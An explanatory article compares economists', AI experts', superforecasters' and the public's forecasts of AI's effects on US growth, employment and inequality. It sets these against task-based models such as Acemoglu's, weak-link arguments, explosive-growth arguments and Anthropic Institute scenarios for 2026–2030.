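Even if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expects growth of only 3.5% a year two decades later. The American economy grew faster between 1951 and 1973, averaging about 4%. Even so, Karger and colleagues calculate that the economy would produce $54.7 trillion in 2050 on the rapid path, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion in the unconditional forecast.

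The economists' unconditional forecast is rather optimistic, even though it is close to the average growth of 2.4% over the five years to 2025. For 2025–2029, it is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that the researchers compared it with. For the late 2040s, the researchers found two other forecasts, of 1.3% and 1.6%, and the economists expect around one percentage point more growth a year than either.

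Economists also forecast modest growth in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. It has recently grown by about 1% a year. The median economist expects it to grow by 1.5% a year in the late 2040s, or by 2.5% if AI progress is rapid. The increase to 1.5% would be about as large as the one that accompanied the information technology boom of the late 1990s.

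The forecasts for work depart further from recent experience. In the rapid scenario, labour force participation falls seven percentage points, from about 62% to 55%, by 2050. It has not been below 60% for a full year since the 1960s, when far fewer women had jobs. Participation falls 2.8 points in the slow scenario, which the researchers treat as the effect of ageing and other causes unrelated to AI. They attribute the remaining 4.2 points of the rapid scenario's drop to AI. That is about 11 million of the roughly 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, which they round to 10 million lost jobs.

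This estimate is accurate only if AI has no effect on participation in the slow scenario, which is doubtful. The US Congressional Budget Office expects participation of about 62% in the late 2040s, while the economists expect 59.2% even if AI progress is slow. If they attributed part of that difference to AI, the estimate is too low. Karger and colleagues also warn that a world of rapid progress would probably differ from one of slow progress in ways unrelated to AI, so the gap between the two scenarios may not be due to AI alone.

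The economists expect unemployment to be only 6% in 2050 after rapid progress, compared with 5% in their unconditional forecast. They therefore expect most people displaced by AI to leave the labour force. They also expect workers' share of national income to fall from 55% to 45%. The median household's real income would still rise, from roughly $81,000 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2050 after rapid progress, or to about $92,000 after slow progress. The richest tenth would gain more, and their share of wealth would reach 80%, which Karger and colleagues note last happened in 1939.

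Respondents also estimated the effects of six policies. Economists expected growth to increase most under a federal programme to accelerate AI, costing about $120 billion a year, and participation to increase most under a job guarantee. These estimates did not determine which policies they supported. Only 13.7% of economists favoured a job guarantee, compared with 57.1% of the public. Retraining for displaced workers had the support of 71.8% of economists, though they expected its benefits to be modest.

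### The spread around the medians

The median forecasts leave out a great deal of uncertainty, especially about the rapid scenario. The next table gives each group's median for 2050 under rapid progress, with the 10th to 90th percentile range in brackets.

| Group | GDP growth | Labour force participation | Wealth of the richest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) | 55% (46–61%) | 80% (70–85%) |
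| AI experts | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) | 54% (46–61%) | 80% (70–90%) |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) | 55% (47–63%) | 75% (65–85%) |
| Public | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) | 58% (53–63%) | 80% (73–85%) |

The AI experts disagreed most about growth. A quarter gave a median forecast of about 3% or less for the late 2040s in the rapid-progress scenario, and another quarter gave 10% or more. The middle half of the economists' answers ranged only from 3.0% to 4.5%.

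The economists' pooled forecast for the rapid scenario gives roughly a one-in-seven chance that labour force participation will be below 45% in 2050, which would mean that tens of millions of people had left the labour force.

The survey provides much less information about explosive growth. An economist who saw a 5% chance of 30% growth could truthfully give a 90th percentile of 7%, because the 90th percentile doesn't depend on how high growth is in the top tenth of cases. The researchers also capped growth at 10% in the pooled distributions so that a few very high answers would not dominate. The forecasts thus show that respondents did not consider explosive growth likely, but not whether they gave it a 5% chance or ruled it out.

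### Whether the conditional forecasts add up

If the economists' beliefs are consistent, their forecasts for the three scenarios should combine into their unconditional forecast. For growth in 2025–2029 they do:

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

The economists took the chance of rapid progress into account, but it made little difference to their overall forecast because they gave it a low probability and expected it to add only about one percentage point to growth.

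The match is partly luck, because the rule that conditional forecasts average to the unconditional one applies to means, and these are medians. A small chance of very fast growth can raise an economist's mean forecast a lot while barely moving the median. Taking medians across a group adds another problem, because the person in the middle on one question may be near the top or bottom on another.

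For 2045–2049, the AI experts' median forecasts were 2.6%, 4.0% and 5.3% under slow, moderate and rapid progress. These combine to about 3.7%, but the experts' median unconditional forecast was 3.0%. This discrepancy doesn't prove that any individual expert was inconsistent.

### Why better AI might not mean much faster growth

The economists gave moderate and rapid progress a combined probability of 61% but forecast economic growth close to normal. To find out why, Karger and colleagues used a language model to identify recurring themes in the economists' written explanations, then checked the results by hand.

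Economists most often gave slow diffusion as their reason. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Their adoption forecasts are consistent with this. The median economist expected generative AI to assist with 10% of work hours in 2030, or 24% if progress is rapid, up from an estimated 3% in 2024.

Another explanation was that power stations, chip factories and data centres take years to build, which limits how much firms can use AI, however capable it becomes. Economists also expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset some of the gains from AI. Karger and colleagues report that several doubted a developed economy could sustain growth of 10% or more, because none ever has. A few thought that rapid progress might reduce output by causing war, unrest or a mass exit from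 work.

Slow diffusion explains the low growth forecasts for 2030 better than those for 2050. If progress up to 2030 is rapid, the median economist expects AI to assist with 62% of work hours by 2050, but still forecasts growth of only 3.5%. One economist suggested that growth would be fastest while firms were adopting AI and would fall once they had finished. A boom in the 2030s would not show up in these forecasts, because the questions cover growth only in 2025–2029 and 2045–2049.

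Respondents who forecast the highest growth expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh demographic and political obstacles. Some questioned whether American GDP would still be a meaningful measure if, for example, most new production took place in space.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that anchoring is another possible explanation. People may have relied too heavily on the historical data displayed prominently beside the survey questions. The median unconditional forecasts for 2025–2029 were all between 2.4% and 2.5%, almost exactly the latest figure on the chart. But past growth is a sensible guide to future growth, and superforecasters named it as their main reason, so the clustering is not by itself evidence of a mistake. Researchers could measure the effect of anchoring by hiding the chart from half of the respondents.

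### Separating disagreement about AI from disagreement about economics

Economists can disagree about growth because they expect different amounts of AI progress or because they expect different effects from the same progress. Karger and colleagues used a variance decomposition to estimate how much each matters. Variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean, and it measures how spread out they are.

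The researchers fitted one bell curve to each economist's three numbers for unconditional growth and another to the three numbers for growth in the rapid scenario. They had not asked for full ranges in the slow and moderate scenarios, so they inferred each economist's forecast for those two combined from the two curves and the weight on rapid progress.

The next step resembles a lottery. Pick an economist at random, pick a scenario using that economist's probabilities, and then pick a growth rate from the economist's curve for that scenario. Many repetitions would produce a wide spread of growth rates, with a standard deviation of 1.49 percentage points for 2025–2029. A standard rule of probability, the law of total variance, then divides the variance into four parts according to what caused the draws to differ:

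| Cause of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Economists expect different growth in the same scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Economists give the scenarios different probabilities | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from uncertainty within each economist's own forecast. Disagreement between economists accounts for only 16.4% of it, and almost all of that disagreement is about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario. The pattern is similar for the late 2040s. For labour force participation in 2050, the share from disagreement about outcomes in the same scenario rises to 39.7%.

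The 0.3% is small even though the economists disagreed about how likely rapid progress is. The upper and lower quartiles of their weights on rapid progress are about 13 percentage points apart. But the median economist expects rapid progress to add only one point to growth, so that gap changes expected growth by just 0.13 points. By comparison, the middle half of their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a difference of 1.6 points.

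The method can produce the opposite result. The researchers imagine two forecasters who expect growth of 8% and 6% after rapid progress, and close to 2% otherwise. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the other 10%. Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are then accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within them for 3%. Disagreements about AI progress can matter much only if people expect AI to change growth considerably.

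### Cunningham's claim about the source of disagreement

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. Karger and colleagues quote him as saying that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thought forecasters disagreed mainly over how fast AI's capabilities would improve, and less over its present economic impact, the speed of adoption or how easily AI services could replace human ones.

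The published forecasts that Cunningham compared differ far more than the survey's medians do. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over a decade range from 0.1% to 30%. A table in Cunningham (2025), *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists many of them with their assumptions. In one of the lowest, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, AI affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years, while a forecast of 18% growth assumes that AI can do every task within twenty. The two forecasts clearly assume different AI capabilities, but the 4.6% also reflects an economic judgement that firms will find it profitable to automate only 23% of the tasks AI could affect.

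The two conclusions therefore describe different groups. Cunningham's is about forecasters who range from sceptics to believers in explosive growth, while the decomposition covers 69 economists who mostly expect modest effects. Karger and colleagues concede that their sample may leave out the most extreme views in the AI industry. If a forecaster expects 30% growth after rapid progress, changing the probability of that scenario by 13 percentage points would change their expected growth rate by more than three points.

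Comparisons between the survey's groups support the researchers' conclusion. The AI experts and the economists gave rapid progress almost the same probability, but if it happened, the AI experts expected growth of 5.3% in the late 2040s and the economists expected 3.5%. Different expectations about AI in 2030 can't explain that gap. The same decomposition for the AI experts alone also attributes far more of their disagreement to different growth forecasts within the scenarios than to different probabilities for the scenarios.

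Karger and colleagues note that the calculation may count some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Each scenario combines many abilities, from writing novels to loading dishwashers, so two people may imagine different AI under the same name. The researchers think this effect is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The categories are also coarse, so one person may picture rapid progress as barely beyond moderate and another as far beyond it.

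Combining the slow and moderate scenarios adds to this problem. The economists disagreed more about the slow scenario than about the rapid one, but the calculation treats any disagreement over slow versus moderate progress as disagreement about economics. This probably doesn't change the result. The median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points, and a rough calculation suggests that this disagreement accounts for one or two of the 16.1 percentage points.

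Some economists' answers also implied an impossible distribution. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, with mean growth of 7% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The gap between the two scenarios would by itself produce a standard deviation of 2 points. If the economist's unconditional range implies a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, no beliefs can fit all of the answers. Karger and colleagues found that 11% to 21% of the economists' distributions were incoherent, depending on the question, and excluded them. Economists who expect a large difference between the scenarios are more likely to fail this test, so excluding their answers may make the scenarios look less important than they are.

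The dates create a more serious problem. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers 2025–2029. Even under rapid progress, the most capable systems might arrive after that period, so the scenario could hardly have a large effect on the forecast. The second growth forecast begins fourteen years after the scenarios end. Two economists who agree about AI in 2030 may expect very different AI in 2045, and the decomposition would count this as a disagreement about economics.

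The survey is therefore good evidence that economists who expect similar AI in 2030 still disagree about its effects. It does not refute Cunningham for the long run, because nobody asked the respondents what AI would be able to do in the 2040s.

### The same questions in LEAP

LEAP's panel answered a shorter version of the survey between 9 February and 2 March 2026, and thought rapid progress more likely than the main study's participants did. The median probability was 20% among LEAP's economists and 15% among its superforecasters, compared with 10% for both groups in the main study. Karger and colleagues take this as early evidence that people now expect faster progress, since their own survey began four months before LEAP's. But the two samples also contain different people, so timing may not be the only cause.

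The economic forecasts hardly differed between the two surveys. The median economist in both expected unconditional growth of 2.5% in 2025–2029. This is consistent with the economists' other answers, because making a scenario ten percentage points more likely should raise the growth forecast by only 0.1 percentage points if that scenario adds one point to growth. Experts may therefore expect faster AI progress than before and barely change their growth forecasts.

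LEAP also includes computer scientists, who were not a separate group in the main study. Under rapid progress, their median forecast for growth in 2025–2029 was 5%, while LEAP's economists gave 3%. For participation in 2050 in the same scenario, the computer scientists expected 50% and the economists 55%. Both groups had read the same description of AI, so this is further evidence that the two professions disagree about its effects.

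### A superforecaster's dissent

One of the superforecasters, who writes under the name Bayesian Investor, thought that many of the survey's forecasts were too cautious by a factor of about ten. The figures in his *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) come from his answers to LEAP in February 2026, because he had kept no record of his answers to the main study. He put the chance of slow progress at 3%, moderate at 48% and rapid at 49%. His median forecast for American growth between 2030 and 2050 was 32% a year, with an 80% range of 11% to 85%.

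At 32% a year, the economy would be almost 260 times as large after twenty years. At the 3.5% that economists expect in the late 2040s after rapid progress, it would double. His range lies entirely above the economists' range of 1% to 7% for that scenario, so growth of 9%, for example, would fall outside both.

He expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s whether progress up to 2030 was moderate or rapid, and thought the difference would change the date by only a couple of years. His high weight on rapid progress therefore does not explain this forecast. He argued that population growth makes an economy grow, and that AI that can do human work has the same effect as a very fast rise in population. Growth would then be limited by something like how fast factories can build robots, and he noted that manufacturing can expand by much more than 20% a year.

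Bayesian Investor also rejected the comparison with electricity and computers. Existing firms had to reorganise before they could benefit from those technologies, whereas he expected AI to create new companies and run most of their operations. These companies would need few employees and could displace slower competitors. If he is right, sufficiently capable AI would speed up its own adoption. He suspected that most respondents had not considered this. He thought some of them might have imagined rapid progress up to 2030 followed by a halt, which would let them avoid making strange forecasts for later decades.

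The argument depends on whether labour is what limits growth. The economists who mentioned power stations, chips and political conflict were describing limits that would remain even if labour became abundant. Bayesian Investor accepted that regulation could keep growth low but saw no reason to treat that as the most likely outcome.

Bayesian Investor was also surprised that the AI experts' forecasts were so low, and wondered whether the company employees who saw the least impact from AI were the most willing to spend a day on a survey. The researchers had listed 2,209 industry professionals, including some duplicates, and only 30 took part. Such low participation could produce a large bias, but there is no evidence of its direction. People who expect AI to transform the economy may have been just as eager to take part.

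He disagrees with the other forecasters mostly about the period after 2030. His median forecast was that AI's effects on the whole economy would start to become obvious in early 2030, and he attributed most of his disagreement about the years before then to the speed of adoption. Ordinary growth up to 2029 would therefore be compatible with both his forecast and the economists'.

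## Economic models behind modest and explosive growth forecasts

Much of the gap between Bayesian Investor's forecast and the economists' comes from different assumptions about whether AI can supply the labour that limits growth. In the models behind modest forecasts, AI makes some existing tasks cheaper, and each brings a one-time gain to the economy. In the models behind explosive forecasts, AI replaces people in both production and research, and the extra output funds more AI.

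### Acemoglu's estimate

One of the lowest forecasts comes from the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Productivity has recently grown by about 1% a year, so it rises by that much in about eight months.

Acemoglu relied on Hulten's theorem, which relates savings on individual tasks to the productivity of the whole economy. If AI cuts the cost of a task by 10%, and the task accounts for 5% of the economy, total productivity rises by about 0.5%. A forecast therefore needs only the share of the economy that AI will affect and the average saving there. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, split these into four factors and give the values that Acemoglu used:

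- Tasks exposed to AI make up 19.9% of GDP.
- Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks.
- AI saves 27% of the labour cost of a task.
- Labour accounts for 57% of the value that exposed work produces.

Multiplying the four factors gives 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7% over ten years. The first two give the share of the economy that AI affects (4.6%), and the last two give the cost reduction there (about 15%).

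The formula multiplies its factors, so tripling any one of them triples the result. The next table replaces Acemoglu's values with the higher ones that Aghion and Bunel prefer.

| Change to Acemoglu's values | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| 60% of tasks exposed | 2.1% |
| AI profitable for 50% of exposed tasks | 1.5% |
| Labour cost saving of 40% | 1.0% |
| All three | 6.8% |

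Acemoglu thought 0.66% was probably too high. Early trials of AI measured easy tasks with a clear standard of success, and he expected smaller savings on work that depends heavily on context, so he lowered his estimate to less than 0.53%.

The formula cannot produce explosive growth with any inputs, because it covers savings on existing tasks but leaves out new products, faster science and the use of AI's output to build more AI. Even if firms used AI for every task and it eliminated all labour costs, the formula would give a gain of 57%, which is about 4.6% a year for a decade and nothing afterwards. The formula relies on Hulten's theorem, an approximation for small changes, so the 57% figure is not a reliable estimate of the effect of such a large change.

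### Higher estimates from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel's preferred values give 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's result. They object most strongly to his 23% figure, the share of relevant tasks for which a computer vision study found that AI was cheaper than people at current costs. That share would reach about 50% within ten years if computing costs keep falling by 22% a year, and about 80% if they fall by 50% a year.

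Aghion and Bunel's other changes are weaker. The 60% for exposed tasks comes from research on which human abilities AI could affect, while Acemoglu's 19.9% comes from ratings of individual tasks. The 40% saving is an average from trials with programmers, analysts and customer service staff, whom AI helps a good deal. The broader measure of exposure probably includes much work where AI helps less, so multiplying it by the 40% saving may exaggerate the gain. Aghion and Bunel's full range, from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, better reflects how much uncertainty remains after the available studies.

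Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate from history. Labour productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% in the 1920s, as factories adopted electricity. In the United States, it rose from 1.4% to 2.2% during the computer and internet boom that began in the mid-1990s. AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year if its effect matched that of electricity, or 0.8 if it matched that of computers and the internet. Both accelerations ended within about twelve years, and Aghion and Bunel expect the gains from adopting AI to end too. The comparison assumes that AI will noticeably raise growth as those technologies did, which is part of what forecasters have to establish.

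Economists at the OECD produced estimates in between. *Miracle or Myth* (2024) estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) estimated gains separately for 65 American industries and found an overall gain of up to 0.9 points. They allowed for the Baumol effect, in which industries that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending and so lower average productivity growth.

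The predicted gains also vary between countries. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) forecasts that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in countries with wide adoption and large knowledge-intensive service sectors such as finance, including the United States and Britain. The forecast gains for several other G7 countries are up to 50% smaller.

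Labour productivity figures are higher than those for total factor productivity because firms respond to better technology by investing, which gives each worker more equipment. In *Miracle or Myth*, the same gains from AI amount to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity. Haskel and Corrado report a range of 0.12 to 3.5 points across published estimates, with Acemoglu's the lowest and one by the consultancy McKinsey the highest. Most of these studies use similar task-by-task accounting, so the thirtyfold range comes largely from different inputs.

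### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a modest forecast without a growth model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. They argue that AI methods can improve very fast, but that useful products develop and spread only as fast as organisations, laws and habits change.

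Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool that many American hospitals adopted, which missed two-thirds of cases when independent researchers evaluated it. Hospitals and regulators become cautious after experiences like this, and they can learn where a system fails only by using it in real conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control of important decisions and, as a result, to spend a growing share of their work supervising AI.

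One objection is that people have taken up chatbots rapidly. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the number of users is a poor measure of adoption, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as much as someone who has reorganised their job around it.

The historical comparison with electricity doesn't settle when AI's gains will arrive. Aghion and Bunel also note that factories took about thirty years to benefit from electricity, but they count from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, which puts the gains in the 2020s. Counting from the launch of ChatGPT would put them in the 2050s. In either case, slow diffusion affects when the gains arrive, so it lowers a forecast for 2030 considerably but does little to limit growth in, say, the 2070s.

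### Weak links

Tasks that AI cannot do at all limit growth more strongly. A carmaker cannot sell cars without brakes, however cheap engines become. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, calls such tasks "weak links" because they limit how much all the other tasks can produce.

Models represent this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below one, tasks need each other, and people spend a shrinking share of their money on the ones that become cheap. At an elasticity of 0.5, total output *Y* follows a simple rule, in which *y* is the amount done of each task:

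1/*Y* = the average of 1/*y* across all tasks

Suppose that *y* is 1 for every task, so *Y* is also 1. If AI then supplies half of the tasks free and without limit, 1/*y* falls to zero for those tasks. The average of 1/*y* across all tasks falls to 0.5, so output only doubles, to 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. By the same rule, output rises by 11% if 10% of tasks become free, tenfold if 90% do, and a hundredfold if 99% do.

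This calculation assumes that everyone stays in their old job. If the people whose tasks became free all moved to the other half of the tasks and doubled the amount done there, output would quadruple. The gain would still be finite, and it would take time, because an accountant would have to retrain to become a nurse.

The result depends heavily on the elasticity. With half of the tasks free and nobody changing jobs, output rises by 26% at an elasticity of 0.25, doubles at 0.5, and increases sixteenfold at 0.8. At 1 or above, output has no limit. Economists have not measured the elasticity well. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use 0.5 but note that published estimates range from below one to above one. Jones and Tonetti assume an even lower value. All of these estimates describe an economy in which people do most of the work, and the elasticity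 could be different if machines did most of it.

Jones and Tonetti also found that the gains from past automation came mostly after firms replaced workers with machines. Firms usually switch when the two cost about the same, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. Machines then keep improving, while people hardly do. In the sectors Jones and Tonetti studied, machines improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers. The gains therefore build up over years, but the tasks people still do increasingly limit the total gain.

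Weak links are a reason to expect modest growth only while there is a substantial share of tasks that AI still can't do. In the example above, automating the first half of all tasks doubled output, but raising the automated share from 90% to 99% multiplied it by ten.

### The argument for explosive growth

The argument for explosive growth begins at this far end, with AI that can do nearly everything people do. Tom Davidson set it out for Open Philanthropy in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). It has five premises:

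1. Over the long run, living standards rise because people discover better ways to produce things, and more people discover more.
2. For most of history, extra output fed a larger population, which produced more ideas and still more output. Growth therefore accelerated over thousands of years.
3. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Extra output no longer created more people, and growth in the leading economies settled at around 2% a year.
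4. AI that could do the work of people, including researchers, would restore the loop, because an economy can turn output into more machines.
5. Nothing else would hold the economy back enough to cancel the acceleration.

The historical premises are plausible but hard to confirm, because estimates of ancient output are poor and a few separate jumps would fit them about as well as a continuous acceleration. The last two premises matter more for a forecast, and a small calculation shows why.

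In an ordinary economy, doubling the number of machines without doubling the number of workers increases output by much less than double. If machines do all the work, doubling them doubles both output and research effort. Discoveries become harder as easy ones run out, and Korinek and colleagues use an earlier estimate which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. Output would then be 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 times as large. Because doubling the machines more than doubles the output available to build the next ones, each round of growth can be faster than the last.

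Such an economy would not reach 30% growth immediately. If output is proportional to the stock of machines, the growth rate equals the share of output people invest times output per dollar of machines, minus the rate at which machines wear out. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital is now worth 3.5 years of output and loses 5% of its value a year. If people invest 25% of output, growth is 0.25/3.5 − 0.05, or about 2%. Growth of 30% would require machines to produce nearly five times as much per dollar, or about two and a half times as much if people invested half their output.

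Davidson took seriously the objection that electricity and computers had left growth at about 2%. He answered that these technologies automated only some tasks, so the number of people still limited both production and research. He also accepted that economists understand long-run growth poorly, and that no economy could grow explosively for very long. He concluded that explosive growth in this century was plausible, and that neither its supporters nor its critics had grounds for much confidence.

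### How Erdil and Besiroglu weigh the objections

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the dispute in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) and added two possible causes of explosive growth to the feedback between output and ideas. The AI workforce could expand very quickly because firms can manufacture computers much faster than people can raise children. A single wave of automation could also raise output enormously in a few years, even if growth slowed afterwards.

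Weak links do not rule out a decade of explosive growth from a single wave of automation, but the automation would have to be both nearly complete and very fast. If AI made 90% of tasks nearly free, output would rise tenfold at an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, even if nobody changed jobs. That would be growth of about 30% a year if spread over nine years, but under 5% a year if spread over fifty.

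Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections and judged most unlikely to be decisive. Regulation was among those they could not dismiss. Governments have held back nuclear power and human cloning and could do the same to AI. But the rewards for allowing AI would be far greater, and each country would worry about falling behind the others. A ban would also become harder to enforce as computing became cheaper.

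Ultimate physical limits are a weaker objection to explosive growth than practical ones. People use less than a thousandth of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even if energy use rose in step with output, output could grow 30% a year for about 26 years before energy use rose a thousandfold. The practical limits are that construction takes years and many experiments cannot run faster, however clever the researcher is. Erdil and Besiroglu left open how much such bottlenecks would slow growth, how fast automation would proceed, and how valuable superhuman abilities would be.

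They concluded that the odds of explosive growth by 2100 are roughly even if AI can broadly replace human labour. They found most of the objections unconvincing, but several small risks can add up to a large one. If nine independent obstacles each had a 7% chance of preventing explosive growth, the chance that none of them would do so is 0.93⁹, or about 52%. The actual obstacles are not independent, since a society that regulates AI strictly may also be slow to approve power stations. If obstacles tend to occur together, the chance of avoiding all of them is higher than 52%.

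Because their estimate assumes that AI can replace human labour, it is not directly comparable with the economists' unconditional growth forecasts.

### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues apply the task-by-task method to a much shorter period, from 2026 to 2030. The Anthropic Institute published their paper in September 2026. The institute belongs to Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models and has a commercial interest in how important people expect AI to be. The paper's economic model also relies partly on records of how people use Claude. The paper includes a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Anthropic's, and the equations and inputs are public, so critics can change any number they distrust.

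The model divides workers into two groups. About 62% have cognitive occupations in management, the professions, sales or offices, where AI can do some of the work. The rest, such as electricians and construction workers, have jobs that AI does not directly affect. To a first approximation, productivity rises by

labour's share of income × share of tasks AI affects × share of that work done with AI × gain where AI is used

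This is nearly Acemoglu's formula. For the substantial scenario, it gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3% by 2030. The 0.45 is a logarithm, equivalent to a productivity gain of 57%.

Unlike Acemoglu's formula, the model tracks what happens to workers and machines. When AI automates a task, the income from it passes from workers to the owners of machines, who then build more of them. Some cognitive workers lose their jobs and look for work in other occupations. Few find it quickly, and pay in cognitive occupations adjusts slowly, so unemployment rises. Workers in the other occupations, the economy's weak links, become scarce relative to what AI makes abundant, and their pay rises. The following table shows the main inputs and the results at the start of 2030.

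| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | | |
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
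| GDP growth over the preceding year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive workers' pay compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' pay compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario raises productivity by 0.7%, the same gain Acemoglu calculated, but in a much shorter time. In the extreme scenario, the first three inputs are each two and a half to about three and a half times as large as in the modest one, and productivity rises by 13.4%, nearly twenty times as much. The American economy has not grown by 15% in a year since the Second World War, and the usual threshold for explosive growth is twice that, at 30%.

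Some results in the extreme scenario depend on assumptions that have little to do with AI. If the economy can add machines only slowly, GDP rises by 21% and the average wage falls by 9%. If it can add them without any increase in their cost, GDP rises by 43% and the average wage rises by 30%. Whether cognitive workers mainly lose pay or jobs depends on how quickly pay adjusts. Their pay falls by 42% and only 2.6% are unemployed if pay is fully flexible, whereas their pay rises slightly but 24% are unemployed if it is very rigid.

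AI's effect on research contributes almost nothing to growth, even in the extreme scenario, where it leaves the stock of ideas 0.6% larger by 2030. In the model, research spending rises only in line with GDP, and extra spending takes decades to have its full effect. The model also leaves out most of the feedback in the explosive-growth argument, because better ideas do not automate further tasks. Korinek and colleagues therefore think this part of their result is probably a lower bound. They also exclude advances in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030.

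Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which presents the model to the public, describes unresolved objections from several economists who read a draft. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could accelerate technological progress.

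Korinek and colleagues give the three scenarios no probabilities and say that the scenarios are not predictions, but that none can yet be ruled out. Nearly all of the divergence comes after 2027, so the economic statistics available in 2026 could hardly distinguish them.

### Placing the public's beliefs on the model

Korinek and colleagues also used the model to work out what ordinary people's views of AI would mean for the economy. In August 2026, they surveyed 10,980 American adults about five things:

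- when AI will match skilled professionals at eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery
- how much people will use it for the tasks it can do
- how much time it will save
- whether it will work alone or with a person
- how long displaced workers will need to find a job in a new occupation

They then converted each person's answers into inputs for the model. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of what it could do. Across respondents, the median results were GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6%, very close to the substantial scenario. A quarter of respondents gave answers implying a GDP gain of about 3% or less, and another quarter gave answers implying 19% or more. Anthropic reports that about 10% of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario, which is different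 from a 10% probability that the scenario will occur.

The results for the economy come only from the 3,259 people, 30% of the sample, who answered all five questions. Those who answered "not sure" to any question may well have had less definite expectations. For every input that the survey did not cover, the researchers used the value from the substantial scenario, which may have pulled the results towards that scenario.

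Respondents to the Anthropic survey did not forecast GDP, but the model translates their beliefs about AI into growth of about 3.6% a year for 2025–2029. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, members of the public forecast GDP growth directly, and their median was about 2.5% a year over the same period. The two surveys had different samples and took place months apart. Even so, the gap may mean that people expect more from AI than their growth forecasts reflect, or that the model turns their beliefs into more growth than they would consider realistic.

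### From a model to a probability

A model gives one result for each set of inputs, so a forecaster who wants a probability has to say how likely the inputs are. Aghion and Bunel found ranges in the literature of 18.5% to 68% for the share of tasks exposed, 23% to 80% for the share of those that are profitable, and 27% to 40% for savings. If each factor is at either the bottom or the top of its range, and all eight combinations are equally likely, the chance of adding at least half a percentage point to annual growth is 25%, because two of the eight combinations do so.

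That calculation treats the factors as independent. But more capable AI would probably be useful for more tasks and also save more on each, so the factors may well be high or low together. If they always were, only two combinations would be possible, and the chance would double to 50%, even with the same range for each factor.

Both figures also assume that the formula is right. A forecaster who allows for explosive growth has to give some weight to a model in which it can happen. For example, they might think there is a 40% chance that AI will be able to replace human labour broadly, early enough in the century to matter, and accept Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds of explosive growth if it can. If explosive growth is otherwise almost impossible, its overall probability is about 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. Economic theory helps estimate the 50%, but most of the evidence for the 40% has to come from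 outside economics.

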